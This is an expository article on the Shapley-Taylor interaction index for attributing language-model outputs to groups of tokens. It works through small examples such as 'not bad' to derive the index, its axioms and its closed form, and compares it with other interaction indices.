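# Shapley-Taylor interaction scores for tokens in language models, and how they differ from minimal token sets

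## Background: measuring the effect of tokens by removing them

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index scores how strongly groups of inputs act together on a machine-learning model's output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) introduced it for deep neural networks in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, and two of the three models they tried it on took text as input. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model processes as single units.

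The Shapley-Taylor index is one of many methods based on ablation, which means removing a token's information by deleting the token or substituting something neutral. An analyst ablates some tokens, runs the model again and compares the outputs. This follows the logic of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies what something contributes by comparing a case that has it with a case that lacks it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that work this way. They define each method by three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results.

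### From a text to a function of the tokens kept

Take a model that scores the sentiment of a text, above zero for praise and below zero for complaint, and give it the text "not bad". Two tokens allow four versions of the text. Suppose the model scores them like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.1 |
| bad | −0.6 |
| not, bad | 0.3 |

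This table is a value function. For any set S of tokens, v(S) is the model's scored output when the analyst ablates every token outside S. The reference input is the text with every token ablated, and effects are measured relative to its score, v(∅). A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ versions, so the table has 1,024 entries for ten tokens and more than a million for twenty.

A model that writes text has no sentiment score, so the analyst must choose another output to measure. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the log-odds of one chosen next token, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. To ablate a word, they replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with a fixed list meant to carry no information. A different replacement or output would give a different v for the same text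 and model.

Attribution uses v to measure how much each token contributed to the change from the reference input to the full text. In the example, that change is 0.3.

Two obvious ways to measure a token's effect give different answers. The first is to remove the token from the full text. Removing "not" lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.6, so its effect seems to be 0.9, and the same method gives 0.4 for "bad". The second is to add the token to the reference input, which gives −0.1 for "not" and −0.6 for "bad". Neither pair of effects adds up to 0.3, since the first sums to 1.3 and the second to −0.7. Methods of both kinds are in use, and Covert and colleagues list several. They disagree because a token's effect depends on which other tokens are present.

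### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley gave a solution to the same difficulty in game theory, which was how to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players whose usefulness depends on who else takes part. When his solution is applied to a text, the players are the tokens. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

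The procedure is to put the tokens in a random order, add them one at a time to the reference input, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives. That change is its marginal effect. The Shapley value of a token is its average marginal effect over all orders. "Not bad" has only two:

- "not" first, then "bad": "not" gets −0.1 and "bad" gets 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4.
- "bad" first, then "not": "bad" gets −0.6 and "not" gets 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9.

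The averages are 0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". (The order of arrival has nothing to do with word order. When "bad" arrives first, it still stands in its own place in the text.)

With n tokens there are n! orders, but many of them put the same tokens ahead of token i, so the average collapses into a sum over sets:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The first bracket is the fraction of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

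Why this average and no other? Because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state formally and which come to this in plain words:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total change, here 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
- Symmetry: two tokens that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
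- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each token's score is the sum of its two scores.

Shapley used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom required any group that determines the value by itself to share all of it. Anyone outside the group has no effect and gets nothing, so the dummy axiom follows from efficiency.

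### What single-token scores hide

On its own, "bad" lowers the model's output by 0.6, the largest effect of any single token in the example, yet its Shapley value is only −0.1. "Not" has a Shapley value of 0.4, although it lowers the output slightly on its own. Both values are correct averages, but they don't show that each word has a quite different effect when the other is present.

A second model might score "not" alone at 0.4, "bad" alone at −0.1 and the two together at 0.3. This model only adds up the scores of its words and does not handle negation, yet its Shapley values are 0.4 and −0.1, the same as the first model's. Someone who sees only these single-token scores therefore cannot tell which model handles negation.

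Sarpong and Commey use an even simpler example, a model that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs are 1, and removing an input replaces it with a reference value of zero, so the output is zero unless both are present. The Shapley value gives each input one half. A model that added one half for each input present would get the same scores.

This gap motivated the work of Dhamdhere and colleagues. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without this interaction needs fixing.

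### Discrete derivatives

To measure the interaction, compare the effect of "not" when "bad" is present with its effect when "bad" is absent. The first is 0.9 and the second is −0.1, so the presence of "bad" makes a difference of 1.0. Starting from "bad" gives the same result: 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. This number is the discrete derivative of the pair. For tokens i and j, and a context T of other tokens already present, the definition is

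δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

In the example, T is empty, and the formula gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.0. For the second model, which adds up its words, it gives 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0. The name comes from calculus, where a mixed second derivative measures how the slope in one direction changes as you move in another.

Larger sets follow the same pattern. The discrete derivative of a set S in a context T is

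δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(T ∪ W), with W running over all subsets of S.

The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller subsets already account for. It may be easier to build the quantity up one token at a time. For example, the derivative of a triple is the derivative of a pair with the third token present, minus the derivative of that pair with the third token absent.

Suppose the text is "not bad at all", with "at all" treated as a single unit. Suppose also that "at all" has no effect alone or with only one of the other words, but adding it to "not bad" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7. The discrete derivative of "not" and "bad" is then 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.4 with "at all" present, compared with 1.0 without it. The derivative of the triple is the difference, 0.4.

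The same pair now has two joint effects, 1.0 in one context and 1.4 in another. In a text of n tokens, a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, so any single score has to select among them or average over them.

### Möbius coefficients

One selection is to take the empty context every time. The discrete derivative of S at the reference input is the Möbius coefficient of S, written a(S):

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), with T running over all subsets of S.

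Game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of the output that appears only when all the tokens of S are present, or, in the wording of *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025), the net contribution that lower levels cannot explain. For "not bad at all" the values are these:

| Tokens kept | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
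| not | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| bad | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| at all | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| not, at all | −0.1 | 0 |
| bad, at all | −0.6 | 0 |
| not, bad, at all | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Adding the coefficients of every subset of a set gives back v of that set. For "not bad" the sum is −0.1 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 0.3, and for all three units it is 0.7. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) proves this for every value function by writing each coefficient in the sum for S as a signed sum of v-values and collecting the terms for each subset R. The value v(R) appears once for every set that contains R and is contained in S, with a plus sign if that set has an even number of tokens more than R and a minus sign if it has an odd number. When R is smaller than S, the plus and minus terms are equal in number and cancel, so the sum is v(S).

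The coefficients contain the same information as v, sorted by which tokens have to be present together. This makes other quantities easy to compute. For example, the derivative of "not" and "bad" in the presence of "at all" is the coefficient of the pair plus that of the triple, 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the tokens of its set, a form that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives from the marginal effects. The split is equal because, when tokens are added in random order, a set's coefficient enters the running total when the last of its tokens is added, and each token is equally likely to be last. In the two-word text, "not" therefore gets −0.1 + 1.0/2 = 0.4, and "bad" gets −0.6 + 1.0/2 = −0.1.

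In the longer text, "bad" also receives a third of the triple's 0.4, which raises its score to about +0.03, even though the model treats the word as strongly negative on its own.

### Synergy and redundancy

*A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) gives the usual convention for interpreting the sign of a pair's Harsanyi dividend: positive means synergy, negative means redundancy, and zero means independence. The dividend of "not bad" is 1.0, which indicates synergy. If "great" and "superb" each scored 0.6 alone and the pair scored 0.7, their dividend would be 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.5. It would be negative because the second word mostly repeats the first.

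The convention needs care when the single effects are negative. If "awful" and "dreadful" have effects of −0.6 each and −0.7 together, they overlap just as much, but the coefficient is +0.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and most of the influential pairs had positive interactions. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the features were substitutes.

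That doesn't change the interpretation of "not bad", even though its two words also have negative effects alone. If "not" added nothing to "bad", the two together would score −0.6 and the coefficient would be 0.1. Such overlap could account for a tenth of the joint effect, and the rest comes from the model's output switching from negative to positive.

Lou and colleagues avoid the problem by treating redundancy as a separate type of relation. They split v into two parts, one whose effects apply when all the words of a set are present (AND) and one whose effects apply when at least one of them is (OR). In one of their prompts, "fly" and "airspace" form an OR pair with an effect of −0.53 on the next token "rules". Either word lowers the score by 0.53, and adding the other doesn't change this effect. They report that 50 to 150 such effects are usually enough to match a model's output on every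 masked version of a prompt. The result is informative because the number is small, since a full set of coefficients can reproduce any function. The small number still calls for some caution, because they choose the split between the two parts to keep the number of effects low.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) raises a sharper objection to signed scores. Its test case has three yes-or-no inputs, and the right answer is whether the number of yeses is odd. Inputs are ablated by replacing them with coin tosses. If any input is missing, the prediction is effectively a coin toss, with an expected squared error of 1/2. With all three present, the error is zero. Any two inputs therefore have no joint effect when the third is missing and a joint effect of 1/2 when it is present. An index that averages these two contexts gives 1/4 for every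 pair, which a reader would mistake for an interaction between two inputs when the model needs all three. Aghilar and colleagues claim this as an exact result for functions of this kind and do not extend it to all models. For each pair, their method reports the largest positive and the largest negative joint effect over all contexts as separate numbers.

### Two questions about the same function

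Covert and colleagues note that removal methods usually condense v either into scores or into a subset of influential inputs. For groups of tokens, interaction indices take the first approach and score each set by its joint effect on the output, which is 1.0 for "not bad". The second approach finds the smallest sets of tokens that produce the output, or that break it when ablated. If any sentiment score above zero counts as praise, the smallest set that produces this verdict on "not bad" contains both words, and ablating either one breaks it.

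## The Shapley-Taylor index: definition, axioms and worked calculations

In "not bad at all", the joint effect of "not" and "bad" is 1.0 without "at all" and 1.4 with it. The Shapley-Taylor index (STII) reduces such effects to one number per set of tokens, and the numbers for all scored sets add up to the change from the reference input to the full text. *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series* (Agarwal, 2019) first described it as an index for players in cooperative games, and the 2020 paper applied it to models.

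### Definition

The analyst first chooses the order of explanation, k, which is the largest size of token set that receives a score. With k = 2, every token and every pair of tokens receives a score, so a text of 20 tokens has 20 + 190 = 210 scores. With k = 3, every triple also receives a score, which raises the total to 1,350.

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the scores in two parts:

- A set S of fewer than k tokens gets its discrete derivative at the reference input, δ_S v(∅). This is the Möbius coefficient a(S).
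- A set S of exactly k tokens gets the average of its discrete derivative δ_S v(T) over all orders of the tokens, where T contains the tokens that come before every member of S.

Sets larger than size k get no score of their own, and their effects are included in the scores of the sets of size k. When k = 1, only the second part applies, and it gives the Shapley value.

### The procedure for pairs

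For k = 2, the single-token scores need no averaging. The score of token i is v({i}) − v(∅), the change when i is the only token in the text. The pair scores come from random orders:

1. Put all n tokens in a random order.
2. For each pair, find whichever member comes first. The tokens ahead of it form the context T.
3. Compute the pair's discrete derivative in that context.
4. Repeat this for every order and average the results for each pair.

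Tokens that arrive between the two members of a pair play no part, because the context stops at the earlier member.

In "not bad at all", with "at all" again a single unit, there are six orders. Only the first arrival matters, since a pair has a non-empty context only when the third unit comes before both of its members. Each row of this table therefore covers two orders:

| First to arrive | not, bad | not, at all | bad, at all | Sum |
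|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| bad | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| at all | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The single scores are −0.1, −0.6 and 0, which sum to −0.7. Adding the pair scores, which sum to 1.4, gives 0.7, the model's score for the whole text. Each row also sums to 0.7, so the scores add up to the model's score within each order, not just on average.

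"Not" and "at all" get 0.13 as a pair, although they have no joint effect unless "bad" is there too. The 0.13 is a third of the triple's coefficient of 0.4. At k = 2 the triple has no score, so its three pairs share the 0.4. The choice of k changes the picture considerably:

| Set | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.53 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| bad | 0.03 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| at all | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
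| not, bad | – | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| not, at all | – | 0.13 | 0 |
| bad, at all | – | 0.13 | 0 |
| not, bad, at all | – | – | 0.4 |

Each column adds up to 0.7, apart from rounding. At k = 3 the scores are the Möbius coefficients, because no set has more than three elements. According to Dhamdhere and colleagues, a larger k mixes fewer effects together but makes the explanation longer.

### The closed form

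Nobody has to list the orders one by one. For a set S of size k, the average equals

I(S) = (k/n) Σ δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where T runs over every set of tokens outside S, t is the number of tokens in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n − 1.

The weight comes from counting. T is the context of S exactly when the tokens of T fill the first t places and a member of S comes next. There are t! ways to arrange T, k choices for the next token, and (n − t − 1)! ways to arrange the rest. Dividing the product of these by n! gives (k/n) / C(n − 1, t). (The 2020 paper reaches the same formula by a longer route, through Möbius coefficients and an integral.)

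For "not" and "bad" the formula gives 2/3 × (1.0/1 + 1.4/2) = 1.13, as before. The empty context has weight 2/3 and the context "at all" has weight 1/3.

These two weights help check published formulas for STII. The appendix of *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on computing interaction scores faster, prints a formula that gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2 here. Those are the weights of the older Shapley interaction index, which averages the same derivatives differently. They would give the three pairs scores of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and all the scores together would add up to 0.9 instead of 0.7. The printed formula therefore breaks the efficiency property that the same appendix ascribes to STII.

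Computing the exact sum still requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ versions of the text. For long inputs, analysts average over a sample of token orders instead.

### The five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues justify the index with five axioms. Four are Shapley's, applied to sets of tokens. Grabisch and Roubens had already extended three of these (linearity, symmetry and dummy) to interactions. Linearity also covers multiplying v by a constant. Efficiency requires the scores of all sets up to size k to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the full text. The dummy axiom is broader than before. If a token changes the output by the same amount in every context, its own score is that amount, and every larger set containing it scores zero.

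The fifth axiom, interaction distribution, is new. If the output is a constant c when all the tokens of a set T are present and zero otherwise, then any proper subset of T with fewer than k tokens gets a score of zero.

The function in the last axiom is a pure interaction because its value doesn't change until every token in T is present. The axiom assigns none of this effect to smaller sets, so a single token's score at k = 2 contains nothing that depends on a second token, and a pair's score at k = 3 contains nothing that depends on a third. Sets of size k are exempt because their scores must include the effects of larger sets for all the scores to add up to the correct total.

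Why is a fifth axiom necessary, when four were enough for the Shapley value? Dhamdhere and colleagues explain this for k = 2. Take a pure interaction among t tokens with a constant of 1. By the dummy axiom, sets that contain any other token get nothing. By symmetry, all t single tokens get the same score, a, and all their pairs get the same score, b. Efficiency then requires

t·a + C(t, 2)·b = 1.

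That equation has two unknowns, and STII solves it by setting a to zero. The paper mentions another solution, which applies the Shapley value twice and makes a equal to b. In the two-word text "not bad", this would split the pair's coefficient of 1.0 equally among "not", "bad" and the pair. The scores would be 0.23 for "not", −0.27 for "bad" and 0.33 for the pair. They add up to 0.3, as do STII's scores of −0.1, −0.6 and 1.0.

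So the first four axioms permit both answers. The STII scores are easier to use for someone looking for negation, since the whole joint effect appears on the pair and "bad" keeps the score it has alone. But that argument for the interaction distribution axiom rests on usefulness, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call the axiom much less natural than Shapley's own and object that it favours the largest scored sets too heavily. They drop it and ask for the best approximation of v instead. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) also notes that the axiom favours the largest sets.

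### Why only one index satisfies them

The uniqueness proof uses the simplest pure interactions. For a set T of tokens, let u_T be the function that is 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function v is v(∅) plus a sum of the functions u_T, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient a(T). By linearity, an index's scores for every u_T determine its scores for every v.

It remains to find the scores for one u_T:

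1. A token outside T never changes the output. By the dummy axiom, every set that contains such a token gets zero, so only T and its subsets can have a score.
2. By the interaction distribution axiom, a subset that is smaller than both T and k gets zero.
3. If T has fewer than k tokens, T itself is the only set left. By efficiency it gets 1.
4. If T has k tokens or more, the sets left are its subsets of size k. By symmetry they all get the same score, and by efficiency these scores add up to 1. Each gets 1/C(|T|, k).

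Each step leaves no choice, so at most one index can satisfy the axioms. The random-order procedure satisfies them, and only efficiency takes some work to show. In a given order, the 1 from u_T goes to a single set of size k, the last k members of T to arrive. For any other set S of that size, the discrete derivative is zero, because either S contains a token outside T or some member of T is in neither S nor its context. Every subset of T of size k is equally likely to arrive last, so each gets 1/C(|T|, k) on average. This extends the argument for the Shapley value, where the last token of a set to arrive receives the set's whole coefficient.

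The proof also gives a second way to calculate the index. For a set S of size k,

I(S) = Σ a(T) / C(|T|, k), with T running over all sets that contain S.

At k = 2, a pair's score is its own coefficient plus a third of the coefficient of each triple that contains it, a sixth for each quadruple, and so on. A joint effect of 1.0 that needs ten tokens therefore adds only about 0.02 to each of their 45 pairs. Someone who reads only the pair scores can't distinguish this effect from 45 separate weak interactions.

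### The connection to the Taylor series

"Taylor" in the index's name refers to Taylor series, which calculate a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Here, the derivatives would be taken at the reference input and used to calculate the value at the full text. But each token is either present or absent, so the function initially has no derivatives.

The multilinear extension, which Owen introduced into game theory in 1972, supplies the missing points in between. Suppose a random process keeps token i with probability q_i, independently of the others. The multilinear extension f(q₁, …, q_n) is the expected output:

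f(q₁, …, q_n) = Σ v(S) × (the product of q_i for i in S) × (the product of 1 − q_i for i outside S).

A value of one half means that the token is present half the time, not that the word is at half strength inside the model.

Now let every token have the same probability q, and write g(q) for the expected output. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N). For "not bad at all", each Möbius coefficient enters with the probability that all its tokens are present:

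g(q) = −0.7q + 1.0q² + 0.4q³.

Taylor's theorem, stopped after the first derivative, gives

g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫ (1 − q) g″(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

The first term is −0.7, the sum of the three single-token scores. The second derivative is 2.0 + 2.4q, and the integral comes to 1.4, the sum of the three pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the match holds for each individual set and for every k. The scores of sets smaller than k are the ordinary Taylor terms at the reference input, and the scores of sets of size k make up the remainder. STII's scores add up exactly because they include this remainder, whereas truncating a Taylor series usually drops it and leaves an error.

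For one set S of size k, the remainder term is

I(S) = ∫ k(1 − q)^(k−1) D_S(q) dq,

where D_S(q) is the expected joint effect of S when each other token is present with probability q. At k = 2 the factor in front is 2(1 − q). It starts at 2 for the reference input and falls to zero for the full text, so the joint effects in sparse versions of the text count for more.

### A linear model with a cross term

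Dhamdhere and colleagues test the index on functions simple enough that most readers will have an opinion about the right answer. One has three inputs, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃.

Each input adds 1 by itself, and the three together add a further c. At k = 2, each single score is 1, since any input alone raises the output from 0 to 1. For the pair x₁ and x₂, the joint effect is zero when x₃ is absent and c when x₃ is present. x₃ comes before both others in a third of the orders, so the pair's score is c/3. The other two pairs also score c/3, so the single and pair scores add up to 3 + c, the output with all inputs present.

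The researchers say they would expect this answer, which keeps the cross term out of the single scores. The Shapley value instead gives each input 1 + c/3. If c is −6, an input that raises the output by 1 on its own gets a Shapley value of −1. STII still gives it 1 and puts −2 on each pair.

The pair scores need more care. The formula for F contains no product of just two inputs, and yet every pair has a score of c/3. A function with three separate pair terms,

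x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + (c/3)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃),

has exactly the same STII scores at k = 2. The two functions differ when one input is missing: the first then gives 2, and the second gives 2 + c/3. Only at k = 3 do the scores tell them apart, with c on the triple for the first function and zero for the second.

### The majority function

The paper's other test function is 1 when at least half of the n inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With more than two inputs, no single input makes up half, so each input's individual score at k = 2 is zero. By symmetry, the pairs share the total of 1 equally. Each gets 2/(n(n − 1)), which is 1/3 for three inputs and 1/45 for ten. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that "majority functions are all about interaction" and find this reasonable.

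Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are present, and 0 otherwise. A pair's joint effect is +1 when the third input is absent, because both members are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either member is then enough. The Shapley-Taylor index weights these effects by 2/3 and 1/3, so the pair's score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The older Shapley interaction index weights them equally and gives zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a fault.

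With ten inputs, five must be present. A pair's joint effect is +1 when three others are present, −1 when four others are present, and zero otherwise. The score of 1/45 is the total weight of the three-input contexts minus that of the four-input contexts. It is positive only because STII gives smaller contexts more weight.

The position of the threshold doesn't affect the scores, even though it changes the rule greatly. Whether any two of the ten inputs are enough or all ten are required, the single scores are still zero and the pairs still share a total of 1, so each pair gets 1/45.

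### Which contexts count most

The closed form shows how much weight STII gives to contexts of each size. At k = 2, a pair has C(n − 2, t) contexts with t tokens, and each has weight (2/n) / C(n − 1, t). Multiplying the two gives the total weight for size t:

w(t) = (2/n) × (n − 1 − t)/(n − 1).

This falls in a straight line as the context grows. For a text of 20 tokens, a pair has 18 others around it, and the weights look like this:

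| Other tokens present | Weight of all contexts of this size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 6 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5.3% |
| 12 | 3.7% |
| 18 | 0.5% |

Contexts that keep at most half of the other tokens, from none to nine, have 145/190 of the weight, or about 76%. The average context has six tokens, a third of those available. Equal weighting would give each context size 5.3%. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, so the bias toward small contexts appears only when k is 2 or more.

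It arises because the context contains only the tokens that come before the earlier member of the pair in the random order. That member tends to come early, so the context tends to be small.

STII therefore gives more weight to joint effects that appear while most of the text is missing. Suppose a review reads "great, not bad", and the model's score is 0.9 whenever "great" is present. Without "great", the scores are those of the original "not bad" example. In the full text "not" and "bad" have no joint effect, since removing either or both leaves the score at 0.9. But their STII score is 2/3 × 1.0 = 0.67, because "great" comes before both of them in only a third of the orders. Now take a pair with the opposite pattern, which has a joint effect of 1.0 when a third word is present and none otherwise. Its STII score is only 0.33. A ranking by STII would put the first pair above the second, although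 only the second has a joint effect in the full text.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the tilt hides real effects by making all 66 STII scores zero at k = 2. Eleven people can work on a task, and one person alone achieves nothing. Once at least two take part, each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2, because some pairs fail to cooperate. A team of five earns 3, but the full team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0.

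The pair score is zero because its weighted terms cancel. Two people have a joint effect of 1.8 with nobody else present, −1.2 with one other person present, and −0.2 with two or more others. Weighting these effects by 10/55, 9/55 and 36/55 gives 0.33 − 0.20 − 0.13 = 0. If each pair subtracts only 0.1, the pair score is +0.1, even though every pair lowers the payoff by 0.1 once two others are at work. Tsai and colleagues would expect a score near −0.1. Some positive contribution is defensible because the first two people need each other, but this applies only when nobody else is present. A reader who sees +0.1 would suppose that pairs help the team in general.

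The single-token scores depend even more on the start. At k = 2 they come entirely from texts with one token present, so the full 20-token text does not affect them. Tsai and colleagues criticise this too. In their example each person gets a score of zero, although they think a score near 1 would better describe a person's contribution.

Raising k from 2 to 3 separates triples from pairs but doesn't correct the tilt toward small contexts. Pair scores are then computed only at the reference input, as single-token scores already were, and triple scores have a stronger tilt than pair scores had. With 20 tokens and k = 3, about 86% of a triple's weight is on contexts that keep at most half of the other 17 tokens.

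## Other interaction indices and how they divide the same effect

At k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor index (STII) shares a triple's joint effect equally among its three pairs. Other indices divide it differently. We can compare them on the AND of three tokens, which outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the 1 on the triple, so there is no other effect to divide. STII gives each pair 1/3 and each single token 0.

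If no joint effect involved more than two tokens, STII and the other indices based on ablation would all give a pair its Möbius coefficient. They disagree about pairs only because some effects involve too many tokens to have their own score.

### The Shapley interaction index

Owen proposed the Shapley interaction index (SII) for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. For a set S of s tokens,

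SII(S) = Σ [ t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)! ] × δ_S v(T),

where T runs over the sets of tokens outside S and t is the size of T.

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the weights with another random order. They fuse the tokens of S into one artificial token, shuffle it with the rest, and compute the discrete derivative in the context of the tokens before it. In the AND, the fused pair comes after the third token in half of the orders, so each pair gets 1/2. Under STII's rule, the third token counts as context in only a third of the orders.

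SII keeps linearity, symmetry and dummy, and its single-token scores are the Shapley values. The recursive axiom makes it unique. It requires the score of tokens i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is absent. This axiom alone determines the pair scores for the three-token AND. If one token is always present, the other two form a two-token AND, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If that token is absent, both values are zero, so each pair scores 1/2.

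SII does not satisfy efficiency. Tsai and colleagues point out that its single-token scores already add up to the total change, so the scores for larger sets would have to sum to zero for efficiency to hold. In the AND example, the single-token scores add up to 1, and the pair scores add another 1.5.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

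BII(S) = (1/2ⁿ⁻ˢ) Σ δ_S v(T).

This is equivalent to including each token outside S with probability 1/2. In the three-token AND, the third token is present half the time, so each pair gets 1/2. A single token matters only when both others are present, so it gets 1/4.

The single-token scores add up to 3/4, so efficiency fails even before any pair has a score. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) notes that every player can have a Banzhaf value of zero in a nontrivial game. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Adding a token then raises the output in two contexts and lowers it in the other two, so all three Banzhaf values are zero, while the Shapley value gives each token 1/3.

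The index lacks efficiency but has a property called 2-efficiency, which is useful for text. If an analyst merges two tokens into one unit, the unit's Banzhaf value is the sum of their values. Suppose the first two tokens of the AND are pieces of one word. Each piece has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the word treated as a unit has 1/2. The word's Shapley value is 1/2 as a unit but 2/3 as two pieces, so it depends on how the model splits the word.

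### n-Shapley values

The n-Shapley values, also called k-SII, repair the sum that SII breaks. The n in the name is the largest set size that receives a score, written k in this notation. At order 2, pairs keep their SII scores and each single token gets

φ(i) − ½ Σ SII({i, j}), with j running over the other tokens.

For the AND, this gives 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. The three single-token scores of −1/6 and the three pair scores of 1/2 add up to 1.

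Efficiency holds again, but the recursive axiom no longer does. If one of the three tokens is always present, the remaining two-token AND has single scores of zero at order 2, so the recursive axiom would give zero for a pair that scores 1/2. The interaction distribution axiom also fails, because the single scores now include part of an effect that requires all three tokens. Each token's single score is negative, which looks odd because no token in the AND ever lowers the output.

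### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues start from approximation. For any version of the text, add up the scores of all scored sets whose tokens are present. The sum should be close to the model's output for that version. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all subsets of S up to size k) ]²,

where μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]. The sum must match v exactly for the reference input and for the full text, which is the efficiency axiom. Tsai and colleagues prove that among indices defined by such a weighted fit, only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together.

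For the AND, all single tokens get the same score x and all pairs get the same score y, by symmetry. The scores must sum to 1 for the full text, so 3x + 3y = 1 and y = 1/3 − x. The predicted output is x for a version with one token and 2x + y = x + 1/3 for a version with two. Both should be zero. With n = 3, these six versions have equal weight, so the best x minimises x² + (x + 1/3)², which gives x = −1/6 and y = 1/2.

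The closed form confirms it. For a set S of s tokens, Faith-Shap equals

a(S) + (−1)^(k−s) × [s/(k + s)] × C(k, s) × Σ a(T) × C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s),

with T running over the sets that contain S and have more than k tokens. For a single token this gives −1 × 1/3 × 2 × 1/4 = −1/6, and for a pair 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2.

Faith-Shap's pair scores of 1/2 alone would give a predicted output of 1/2 for every two-token version. Its negative single-token scores correct this to 1/6, while STII's scores give 1/3. Over the six versions, the squared errors add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for STII.

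Faith-Banzhaf, a closely related index, weights all versions equally and doesn't require an exact match on any of them. For the AND, it scores each token −1/4 and each pair 1/2, with a constant of 1/8, so it predicts 7/8 for the full text.

### The full table of Möbius coefficients

An analyst can also report every Möbius coefficient. For the AND, the coefficient is 1 on the triple and zero everywhere else. The full table satisfies efficiency, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution, but a text of 20 tokens has more than a million coefficients. If the table stopped at pairs, every entry for the AND would be zero and efficiency would fail.

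STII, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients when k equals the number of tokens, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes for n-Shapley values. Each index can also be computed from these coefficients. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) do this for a family that includes SII, the Banzhaf index and the Möbius coefficients themselves. A set's score is a weighted sum of the coefficients of the sets that contain it, and the weights depend only on the sizes of the sets.

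For a pair, the weights are as follows:

| Tokens in the joint effect | STII | SII | Banzhaf | Faith-Shap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 1/45 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 3/55 |

In the SII column, a pair's score is 1/(t − 1) because the fused pair must come after all t − 2 other tokens of the effect, which happens in one order out of t − 1. Banzhaf instead includes each of those other tokens with probability 1/2, so the pair's score is 1/2^(t − 2). Both indices give 1/2 when the effect has three tokens, but with ten, SII gives a pair about 28 times as much as Banzhaf does. The single-token scores of n-Shapley and Faith-Shap also agree at three tokens but differ at four, where they are −1/4 and −1/5 respectively.

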